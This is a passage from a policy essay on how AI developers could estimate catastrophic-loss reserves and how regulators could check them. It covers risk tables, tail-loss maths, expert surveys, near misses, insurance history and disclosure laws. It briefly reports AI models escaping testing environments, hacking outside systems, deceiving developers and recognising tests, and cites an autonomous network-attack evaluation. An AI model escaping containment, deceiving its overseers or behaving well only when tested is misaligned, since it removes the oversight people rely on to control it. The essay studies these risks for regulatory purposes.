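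Scholars disagree more broadly about how much courts should do. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) responds to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, but would consider requiring official approval before a model's release, as with new drugs, if warning shots turn out to be rare.

### A sample risk list

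A developer's list might start with the entries below. The last column assumes that the law gives victims a claim.

| Risk | Who might owe damages | Could money compensate? | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attack with a model's help | Attacker, developer | Partly, if the attack is small enough | Yes, up to a stated size |
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Attacker, infrastructure operator, developer | Mostly | Yes |
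| Loss of control of a model | Developer, perhaps a customer running the model | Only if people regain control | Yes, for contained incidents |
| Same failure at many customers | Customers, developer | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary claims, such as copyright | Developer, sometimes customers | Usually | No, unless they accumulate |
| Human extinction | Nobody who could pay | No | None |

A terrorist who releases a virus will rarely have enough money to compensate the victims, so they would seek compensation from the developer. At an assumed $10 million per death, a large developer could pay the $2 billion cost of an attack that kills 200 people, but not the $10 trillion cost of a pandemic that kills a million. The developer's assessment should therefore state the largest attack that its reserve would cover, instead of treating "biological attack" as a single event with a fixed cost.

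A cyberattack on a power grid is better suited to a reserve because many of the losses are financial. If the grid operator ignored a known weakness, it might share the blame. The model bill sets no minimum dollar loss for disruption of critical infrastructure, so whether a one-day power cut qualifies would depend on how "significant" is interpreted. Under the EU directive, the family of a hospital patient who died in the power cut might have a claim against the developer, but a factory that lost a week's production would not.

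When a model escapes its developer's control, there may be no criminal or careless customer to blame. In a July 2026 press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described an advanced AI system that had just broken out of its developer's testing environment and reached other systems. European product liability might not apply to such an incident, because a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. The model bill covers development and training as well as release. A reserve could pay to repair hacked systems after a brief escape, but it would be useless if people permanently lost control of a model powerful enough to resist them.

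Suppose a faulty update causes 20,000 business customers to lose $500,000 each, or $10 billion. If their contracts limit each claim to $50,000, the developer owes $1 billion. The model bill would override those limits if the losses counted as property damage, but lost sales and the cost of bad decisions might not count. The customers might also have to compensate their own clients, which could bankrupt some of them before they recovered anything from the developer.

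Ordinary claims arrive often enough for a developer to plan for them and cover them through its prices and provisions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes one week of October 2026 in which eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs sued the company. Money can fully compensate a copyright owner, for example, because a licence has a price. But the model bill adds up all the deaths that one developer's models cause over twelve months. A hundred separate deaths could therefore count as a catastrophe, so the developer can't leave wrongful-death claims out of the reserve just because each one is small.

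A reserve could not compensate anyone for human extinction, or for a disaster that destroyed the legal system, even if many people survived it. The developer's assessment should still list both. A bank has to document why it assigns no capital to a material risk, and a developer could likewise enter zero, explain that compensation is impossible, and describe what it is doing to prevent the disaster. Without these entries, the assessment could show only a smaller reserve for a model that had become more dangerous, because part of its risk had shifted from killing a million people to killing everyone.

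## Estimating a catastrophic loss with no loss history

For each risk that needs a reserve, a developer has to estimate how often an incident might happen and how much the developer would owe if it did. A bank can start with its own past losses, even if few were large. Many people have sued AI developers, but none of those suits followed a disaster on the scale a reserve would cover.

### What a clean record proves

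A developer could point out that neither it nor its competitors have ever caused a catastrophe. To see how much that proves, let *p* be the chance that a developer causes one in a given year. If the years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The record rules out a value of *p*, at 95% confidence, if a developer with that value would have stayed clean less than 5% of the time. The highest value still possible is therefore the solution to:

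*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

When *n* is large, the answer is very close to 3/*n*.

| Loss-free developer-years | Highest annual rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 (five developers, four years each) | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Five developers would have to operate for about 600 years without a catastrophe to support a rate of 1 in 1,000 years per developer. Four years without a catastrophe at each of them rule out only rates above about 14% a year, and few people would have suggested a rate that high.

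Twenty years without a catastrophic loss are some evidence about the loss rate, but they help least in estimating the low rates that matter most for a reserve. Suppose a regulator initially thinks that annual rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 are equally likely. After 20 years without a loss, it should lower the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 11%. If the two candidate rates are instead 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the same record lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 45%.

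Even this is generous, because it treats every developer-year as an independent test of the same thing. Developers train similar models by similar methods, and the models change quickly. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, an eightfold increase each year. Insurers usually approach a new risk by selling limited cover and expanding it as loss data accumulate. Trout's group, which includes several insurers, thinks this will not work for AI because the data will always lag behind the systems in use.

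*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects results from a test in which a model attempts a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Two models released in February 2026 failed all ten of their attempts. In April, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two attempts out of ten and Claude Mythos Preview in six. No earlier model had completed the attack, so a clean record from before 2026 is little help in estimating what the newer models might do.

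Small samples are a problem in testing too. As Anterola and colleagues note, two successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. They list the models that failed ten times as having a success rate below 5%, but by the formula above, ten failures rule out only rates above 26%. Ruling out rates above 5% would take 59 failures in a row. A developer can run more tests, though it can't produce more years of loss history. But models succeeded more often when they had more computing power, so a run of failures is evidence only about how they perform with the amount the testers allowed.

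### A worked example

The developer could turn to scenarios instead, much as British supervisors do when they estimate a bank's operational risk. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the developer's experts agree that, if a catastrophic incident happens, there is a 50% chance that it will owe more than $1 billion and a 10% chance that it will owe more than $20 billion. If the damages follow a Pareto distribution, those two points determine the whole curve. Moving from $1 billion to $20 billion makes a loss five times rarer, so 20^*α* = 5 and:

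*α = ln 5 / ln 20 ≈ 0.54*

The developer also needs to know how often incidents happen. If there are *λ* a year on average, the 1-in-1,000-year loss is the value of *x* for which:

*λ × P(L > x) = 0.001*

With one incident every 50 years, *λ* is 0.02, so the developer needs the loss that 5% of incidents exceed. On the curve, this loss is about $73 billion. The last column of the table shows the result if the experts instead think one incident in ten will cost more than $10 billion.

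| Frequency of incidents | Share of incidents above the 1-in-1,000-year loss | 1-in-1,000-year loss | The same, if one in ten exceeds $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 500 years | 50% | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Once in 50 years | 5% | $73 billion | $27 billion |
| Once in 10 years | 1% | $1.45 trillion | $270 billion |

Twenty developer-years without an incident do not rule out any of these rows, since even one incident every ten years, or 10% a year, is below the 14% limit. The severity figures are almost as troublesome. Halving one of them cuts the middle result by nearly two-thirds, and neither group of experts could prove the other wrong.

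The result is just as sensitive to assumptions about legal liability. If victims would win damages after only a quarter of incidents, the developer would have to pay once in 200 years instead of once in 50, and the $73 billion would fall to $5.5 billion.

A regulator that doesn't know which row is right would set the reserve too low by picking the middle one. If the three frequencies are equally likely, their average is about 4% a year, and the 1-in-1,000-year loss at that frequency is $272 billion. Accounting for the uncertainty raises the reserve because most of the danger comes from the possibility that incidents are frequent.

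### When the average loss is infinite

When *α* is below 1, the average loss is infinite. With *α* at 0.54, an incident that costs ten times as much is only about 3.5 times as rare. Incidents costing between $10 billion and $100 billion therefore add about 2.9 times as much to the average as those costing between $1 billion and $10 billion. The next band, up to $1 trillion, adds 2.9 times as much again, and the total keeps growing without limit as larger incidents are included.

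No incident can cost more than everything people own, so the true average loss must be finite. But that average depends mostly on where the tail ends, and the experts know less about that than about anything else in the calculation.

Some of the methods that banks use also stop working. Banks subtract expected loss when they calculate economic capital and cover it through their prices, but the developer has no finite expected loss. Sharing the risk usually reduces the capital that each member of a group needs, but here each member needs more. Suppose two developers each expect an incident every 50 years and would each need $73 billion alone. Together they expect one every 25 years, and their joint 1-in-1,000-year loss is about $264 billion, far more than the $146 billion they would need separately.

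A legal cap on the developer's liability makes its average payment per incident finite. With a cap of $200 billion, the figure Trout offered as an example, the average is about $12 billion. With a cap of $1 trillion it is about $26 billion, so the choice of cap still matters a lot.

The $200 billion cap does not change the first two rows of the table, but it cuts the third from $1.45 trillion to $200 billion. Any frequency above about once in 29 years now gives the same result, so experts no longer have to agree on whether incidents will come every 20 years or every five. The cap does not reduce the harm, and somebody else bears any loss above it.

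### Asking experts how often

Researchers often estimate the frequency of rare events by asking specialists for probabilities, a method called expert elicitation. In one version, the Delphi method, the specialists give their estimates, learn what the others think, and revise their own.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, asked experts about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and, if one does happen, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives a crude estimate of about 16% by 2031, or roughly 3% a year for the whole industry. If five developers shared that risk equally, each would expect an incident about once in 170 years. The worked example would then give a 1-in-1,000-year loss of about $8 billion.

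MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports much higher estimates from a different panel. In its Delphi study, 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. They put the chance at 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The panel therefore gave this one category a higher chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 than the other survey gave all of AI by 2031, even though the panel's threshold was a million deaths rather than 50.

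The two surveys differ partly because the MIT study also counted intangible harms, such as the collapse of democratic norms, and reported the experts' mean estimate, which a few very high answers can pull up. The other survey reported the median. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance for each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years, which is probably not what the experts had in mind. A developer that wanted a small reserve could justify it by citing the survey with the lower estimate.

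The experts' answers also depend on how quickly they expect AI to improve. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, a twelvefold difference. The same experts forecast that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, which have a track record, would be $46 billion in 2031 with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

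Experts can also misjudge how fast AI is moving. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most did not expect a model to reach that level until after 2030. The institute then found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, so by the experts' own estimates the annual risk was five times their baseline.

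To use these figures, a developer would have to estimate its share of a worldwide risk. The increase from 0.3% to 1.5% is 1.2 percentage points a year, or 0.24 points each if split equally among five developers. If claimants had the same chance of winning in court as in the earlier example (7.5% under negligence, 60% under strict liability), the annual chance of a judgment against each developer would be 0.018% under negligence and 0.14% under strict liability. Only the strict liability figure is above the 1-in-1,000 threshold.

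The same experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. They put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. A developer might cite such estimates to argue for a smaller reserve, but it controls only the first of those measures.

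Forecasters tend to disagree more as the event becomes more extreme. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares biorisk experts with superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting other events. For a catastrophe caused by engineered pathogens, the median estimate was 3% among experts and 0.8% among superforecasters. For human extinction from the same cause, it was 1% among experts and 0.01% among superforecasters. No reserve would cover extinction, but the pattern is discouraging for anyone who wants experts to estimate a 1-in-1,000-year loss.

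### Breaking the disaster into steps

Experts may find it easier to judge one step of an attack than the chance of the whole disaster. A fault tree starts with the disaster and works back through everything that has to go wrong first. If the attacker must complete every step, the analyst multiplies the probabilities. If any one of several routes is enough, the analyst calculates the chance that they all fail and subtracts it from 1. For two routes that work 30% and 20% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. Anterola and colleagues warn that treating alternative routes as a single difficult step makes an attack look less likely than it is.

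Multiplying the estimates for each step also multiplies their errors. If an analyst underestimates each of five steps by a factor of two, the result will be 32 times too low. Independent errors partly cancel, so a typical error might be closer to a factor of five. But an analyst who is too optimistic about one step may be too optimistic about the others.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses a chain of this kind to estimate the chance that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic. The model has six parameters:

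- the number of people with a relevant background
- the share of them who could make a virus
- the share whom the authorities would catch or stop
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack spreads into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Suppose AI helped attackers with planning and raised the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus like influenza by ten percentage points. Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by an attack would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure. That would be about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work, and their median estimates were 0.1% without this AI help and 0.6% with it.

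Righetti's whole range is above 1 in 1,000, so the standard that banks use would cover an epidemic of this kind for the world as a whole. The range is less helpful for one developer, whose share of the risk could be above or below 1 in 1,000. The model is also more useful for estimating frequency than cost. Its central estimate is 2.5 million deaths, or $25 trillion at an assumed $10 million per death, so the size of the reserve would depend entirely on the legal limit.

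Righetti's results are close to those of the biology survey, but the two are not fully independent, because the Forecasting Research Institute helped run the review. Anterola and colleagues tried a similar breakdown of a biological attack and decided that there was too little evidence for a numerical estimate. Existing tests mostly measure what a model knows, and some of the later, practical steps have no agreed tests. Righetti fills those gaps with judgement and reports how uncertain it is.

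### Modelling cyberattacks

More data exist on cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine scenarios, each with a different kind of attacker and target. They calculated annual loss by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They first estimated these factors for attackers with little or no AI, then estimated how each would change if an AI model could solve test problems of a given difficulty. They repeatedly drew random values from each expert's range to produce a distribution for the annual loss. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available at the time increased the expected loss.

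Nine human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the rest, the researchers used language models to simulate experts. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate. In another scenario, espionage by the most capable attackers, the simulated experts' answers implied that AI would reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues think this was partly because the simulated experts gave ranges that were too narrow and left out the worst outcomes.

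*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put one question to 241 language models, cautions that their answers are not independent judgements and probably echo their training data, including published surveys of experts. A developer could cheaply and easily consult a thousand simulated experts and still get only a few old surveys repeated many times. Human experts make mistakes too. One of the nine gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently having ignored the starting point.

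The main weakness of these cyber models for setting a reserve is that they estimate the average annual loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, enormous attacks could account for much of the harm and that experts struggle to allow for them when estimating an average. They suggest modelling those attacks separately, and they say their approach would not work for entirely new kinds of attack.

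The cyber estimate by Anterola and colleagues shows why the average can mislead. They calculate that making a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview publicly available would cause about $68 billion of extra harm a year. The inputs are their own assumptions, scaled to an estimate of global cybercrime that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. About 73% of the $68 billion comes from phishing and other common attacks, each of which does little damage. The victims would be many and scattered, and most would have little chance of suing the developer. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If that help prevented half the harm from common attacks, the total would fall to $43 billion.

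More capable attackers account for the other $18 billion or so. This part is closest to what a catastrophe reserve would cover, but it is still an annual average. A developer would need to know how much of it comes from frequent $10 million attacks and how much from a very rare $500 billion one.

### Counting near misses

A developer with no catastrophes may have had several near misses, such as a model escaping from its testing environment. Suppose five developers record six near misses in four years, and experts judge that one in 50 would have become a catastrophe. Six near misses in 20 developer-years is 0.3 a year, so the estimated rate of catastrophes is 0.6% a year for each developer. With so few events, the true rate of near misses could plausibly be from 0.11 to 0.65 a year, which puts the catastrophe rate between 0.2% and 1.3%. This estimate is much more informative than one based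 on the absence of catastrophes alone, which rules out only rates above 14%.

The one-in-50 figure is the weak point. If it should be one in ten, the estimate is five times too low, and there are no catastrophes to check the figure against. The count of near misses is also easy to distort. Developers that monitor their models closely will find more near misses than those that don't, and if each report increased a developer's reserve, the developer would have a reason to stop looking for them.

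Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymous database of near misses, modelled on NASA's aviation reporting system, with compulsory disclosure for severe AI incidents. Anonymity would probably encourage developers to report. But the regulator could then use the near misses only to estimate an industry-wide rate, since it would not know which developers had them.

The same group suggests using models' test scores in place of loss data. A tester can repeat a test hundreds of times, which solves the small-sample problem, but somebody still has to convert the score into a rate of losses. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) tried that conversion by asking cybersecurity experts to interpret results from one set of hacking problems. It concluded that the field needs tests that match the steps in a risk model more closely.

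### How insurers priced disasters with few records

Trout reviews how insurers have priced new kinds of disaster in the past and is fairly positive about their record on risks they knew existed, even when they had little data. Trout works for an AI underwriter, so the reported successes are worth double-checking.

The best example is nuclear power. A 1981 study calculated that insurers' premiums implied about one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years. An official American study from the 1970s had used fault trees to estimate one in every 20,000. Supporting that estimate from experience alone would have taken about 60,000 reactor-years without an accident. A 1992 study of the accident data found that the insurers had been closer.

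But the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, so the premiums in the 1981 study may have reflected a warning that came too late for the official study. Insurers also add a margin for profit and uncertainty, so an accident rate inferred from their premiums can be higher than the rate they expect. They also limited what they would pay. The American nuclear insurance pool has not substantially increased its inflation-adjusted maximum cover since 1957, so its record is mostly evidence about pricing the first part of a large loss.

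The pool's engineers inspected each power plant and added a surcharge where they found more risk. According to Trout, their ratings correlate with the nuclear regulator's reports, though there have been too few accidents to test the ratings directly. An AI insurer might similarly be able to rank developers by risk without knowing the true chance of a catastrophe.

Before September 2001, American insurers generally covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September then cost them $32.5 billion. Many insurers stopped covering terrorism or raised their prices sharply. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

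Cyber insurers have done better so far. The NotPetya attack in 2017 led to about $3 billion of insured losses, but American cyber insurers' claims that year came to only 32% of premiums, partly because their policies exclude or limit many catastrophic losses. Claims jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and coped fairly well, but cyber insurers had not considered what would happen if everybody suddenly worked from home.

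A few profitable decades for insurers are weak evidence about a 1-in-1,000-year loss, just as a developer's clean record is. But insurers clearly did worst when they had not listed the risk at all.

Insurers' prices roughly indicate how likely they think a catastrophic AI loss is. After talking to insurers, Trout expected that a few might cover a developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Cyber cover typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit. Insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims. If they did so here, and every claim reached the limit, the price would imply a claim every 17 to 42 years. That is more frequent than in the middle row of the worked example, although part of the price is presumably a charge for uncertainty.

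### A rough number or an implicit zero

The case for estimating the loss anyway is that holding no reserve amounts to an estimate of zero. American insurers charged nothing for terrorism because they had not thought hard about it, and almost any guess would have been better. Zero is also the estimate that suits a developer best. A regulator that waits for reliable data may not get them until after a catastrophe.

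Numbers also make disagreements easier to resolve. If two experts both call a biological attack "unlikely", they may not realise that one means 0.01% a year and the other 1%. Murray and colleagues defend their cyber estimates on the grounds that experts can find the exact step on which they differ. But they also advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions yet, which would include setting a reserve requirement.

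*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to the lack of reliable estimates for rare, high-impact events such as biological attacks. It suggests that this may be why researchers more often test how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, which they can measure. Estimating the loss itself risks false precision, because people may forget that a figure of $73 billion rests on two guesses about severity and one about frequency. A developer could report $60 billion one year and $50 billion the next and claim that it had become safer, when its experts had only adjusted their guesses slightly.

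A conservative reserve requirement also has a cost. If the right figure is $1 billion and the regulator insists on $73 billion, the developer has to raise another $72 billion from investors, who will expect a return on it every year. Some developers would give up, including some whose models were worth the risk. If the regulator sets the figure too low instead, victims could go without tens of billions of dollars in compensation, but only if the catastrophe happens. People who think a catastrophe is very unlikely will therefore worry more about setting the figure too high.

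The rough number seems better than zero, provided that it is used only for coarse judgments. A regulator can use it to judge whether a risk is near the 1-in-1,000 threshold and whether the loss is likely to reach the legal limit. In the worked example, a regulator that thinks incidents happen at least once in 29 years can require $200 billion without estimating the frequency more precisely. The regulator should ignore the difference between one developer's figure of $60 billion and another's of $80 billion, because a small change in one expert's guess could reverse their order.

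## What a regulator could verify in a developer's assessment

Suppose a developer submits an assessment that sets its reserve at $20 billion. The developer uses the severity curve from the earlier worked example, in which one incident in ten costs it more than $20 billion, and expects one incident every 100 years. A loss above $20 billion should then happen once in 1,000 years. The table covers the assessment line by line.

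| Line in the assessment | What the regulator could ask for | How far it could check |
|---|---|---|
| Board approval | Minutes and the papers directors saw | Can inspect |
| Incidents and near misses | Raw logs, interviews with staff | Can inspect |
| Contracts and promises of reimbursement | The contracts, the other party's accounts | Can inspect |
| Usage | Server and billing records | Can inspect, unless the developer has released the weights |
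| Security controls | Access records, attempted break-ins | Can inspect |
| Assets held | Confirmation from whoever holds them | Can inspect |
| Dangerous capabilities | Repeat tests on the model | Can partly test |
| Strength of safeguards | Its own attempts to get past them | Can partly test |
| Annual chance of an incident | Experts' estimates and reasoning | Cannot confirm |
| Size of the worst losses | Scenarios and the fitted curve | Cannot confirm |

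The developer could have perfect answers on the first eight lines, and the $20 billion would still come almost entirely from the last two.

### What developers must already disclose

Some of this material already exists. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 is in force (the full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table shows what these two laws require of developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

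| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and review it every year | The same |
| Each new model | Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' role | The same |
| Internal use of models | Send the state a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months | The same |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened |
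| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither law requires an annual probability, an estimate of damages or a list of assets that could pay them, so a developer could comply fully without working out what it might owe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and giving government the means to check their claims. The state still needs more capable evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents.

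New York's AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The office can add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. This power might let it require an estimate of damages, but probably not a reserve. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general has since created a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that New York share confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

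The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is capable enough to belong to this class. The American laws start at ten times that amount. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, so the regulator sees more than the public does. The code does not call for a reserve either. Under the timetable in the original Act, the European Commission could begin to enforce the Act's duties with fines in August 2026.

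### Records, contracts and assets

The regulator can read board minutes to see whether directors discussed the worst scenarios or merely approved a summary. It can ask a bank or custodian to confirm that the developer's assets exist and that no lender has a prior claim on them. Contracts are also fairly easy to check. If the developer expects a customer to reimburse it for damages, the regulator can read the clause and then look at the customer's accounts to see whether it could pay.

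Usage records show how many hospitals or power companies rely on the same model, which helps a regulator judge how far one fault could spread. They don't help with a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't see what people do with their own copies.

Security is harder to verify. The regulator can check who has access to a model's weights and hire specialists to try to steal them. A successful break-in proves a weakness, but a failed attempt is only limited evidence of security, because other attackers, or the same specialists at another time, might succeed.

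Incident logs are probably the most valuable records, but current laws cover only some incidents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a rogue AI hack involving OpenAI. Under the law's definitions, which New York also uses, a loss of control that injures nobody is not reportable unless it causes catastrophic property damage or the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Yet a harmless escape is a near miss, and records of near misses would help to estimate how often disasters happen. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. It also announces recommendations for wider incident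 reporting, which are not yet law.

The wording of a wider duty could take years to settle. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

A regulator with access to the raw records could estimate how many incidents a developer had missed, using a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the developer logged 40 near misses last year. The regulator's staff search the same records independently and find 30, of which 20 are already in the developer's log. The log therefore contains two-thirds of the incidents the regulator found. If it also contains two-thirds of all incidents, there were about 60, and both searches missed about ten. If both sides use similar software to search, they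 will tend to miss the same incidents, and the true total will be higher than 60.

### Testing capabilities and safeguards

Tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. A model that completes an attack is capable of it, but one that fails may have had too little computing power or the wrong tools, or somebody may later find a better way to draw the ability out. Models also often identify a situation as a probable test, which makes good behaviour there weaker evidence of safety.

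Suppose a developer states in its assessment that 1% of dangerous requests get past the model's safeguards. The regulator's testers make 500 attempts and 15 succeed, a rate of 3%. From this sample, the true rate is probably between 1.7% and 4.9%, so the regulator can reject the developer's figure.

The correction's effect on the chance of a catastrophe is less clear, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt is independent, 50 attempts give a 39% chance of at least one success when the success rate is 1%, and a 78% chance when it is 3%. After a few hundred attempts, the attacker will probably succeed at either rate. Much depends on how quickly the developer notices and closes the account. The regulator can check this in the records, but it can't check how many skilled attackers will try.

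OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed federal rules on outside testing in June 2026. Under OpenAI's blueprint, which Khan analyses clause by clause, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate the most capable models before release, once it had enough expertise and staff. It could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

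Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* relied on developers to certify their own compliance and gave them 30 days to correct violations. Anthropic later proposed a stricter system, modelled on aviation regulation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

For a reserve, the test results matter more than the power to block. Either plan could give a financial regulator evidence that the regulator could not easily produce itself. But OpenAI's deadline rule would be a bad one to copy because, as Khan points out, it makes oversight weakest when the evaluator is busiest. A reserve rule could instead give no credit for safeguards until somebody has finished testing them.

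Two of the main risks in OpenAI's blueprint have no agreed measure: loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. CAISI would have to work out the methods with the developers it was assessing. Khan accepts that most of the expertise is inside the companies, but wants the public body to publish its methods and have the final say over them.

### The probability and the worst loss

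No record or test can confirm that incidents will happen once in 100 years rather than once in 50. On the same severity curve, once in 50 years means a reserve of $73 billion. The companies don't seem to have a better estimate in private that they could hand over. *紐約AI監管開第一槍* (張, 2026) reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not clearly say how great the risk of catastrophe was, and that most avoided the question of whether their companies should be legally liable.

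The regulator can at least look for contradictions. If the developer's chief executive has publicly put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% over the next three years, the developer needs to explain in the assessment why it uses 1% a year. The regulator can also ask which experts the developer consulted, and whether it left out any because their estimates were high.

A developer could set out its reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies already write them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case has to make a claim about outcomes. Besides showing that it ran the best available tests, a developer must explain why the results mean that the risk is acceptable. The reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

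A safety case would suit a reserve because the developer must connect its evidence to its number. But the connection can be very weak. Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case defines unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the formula for clean records, a developer would need about 30 million years without such an event to support a claim that its risk is below that level. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and their sample argument rests on the model being unable to do serious harm, not on a loss record. They also report criticism that safety cases give false assurance because they are hard to write and review well. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

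Verifying one part of the calculation can leave most of the uncertainty in place. Suppose the annual chance of an incident is the product of four quantities, such as the number of attackers and the share who get past the safeguards, and the developer's estimate of each could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product could be wrong by a factor of about 100. If the regulator determines one quantity exactly, the product could still be wrong by a factor of about 54.

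A regulator can check a loss estimate more easily when the event is modest and well defined. For a three-day power cut in a large city, for example, it can compare the developer's figure with the cost of past power cuts, since a spoiled vaccine costs the same whether a storm or a hacker cut the power. It has far less evidence for checking estimates of an attack several times larger than any on record, but a 1-in-1,000-year loss depends mainly on events of that size.

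### Which bank supervisors' tools still work

A regulator could back-test a developer's forecasts, that is, compare them with results, for events that are more common than catastrophes and that the developer ought to understand, such as next year's near misses or the next model's score on a hacking test. Back-testing doesn't work for catastrophes, because a few years without one prove so little. Suppose the developer predicts two near misses and has seven. If its forecast had been right, the chance of seven or more would have been about one in 220. That would be a good reason to trust the developer's estimate of catastrophes less, though it would not show that the estimate was wrong.

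A regulator could also build its own comparison model, with the same severity curve and scenarios for every developer. Nobody has the data to make that model more accurate than the developer's, but it would help find the source of a disagreement. If the regulator's model gives $60 billion and the developer's gives $20 billion, the developer would have to say which assumptions account for the $40 billion difference, and the two could then debate those assumptions.

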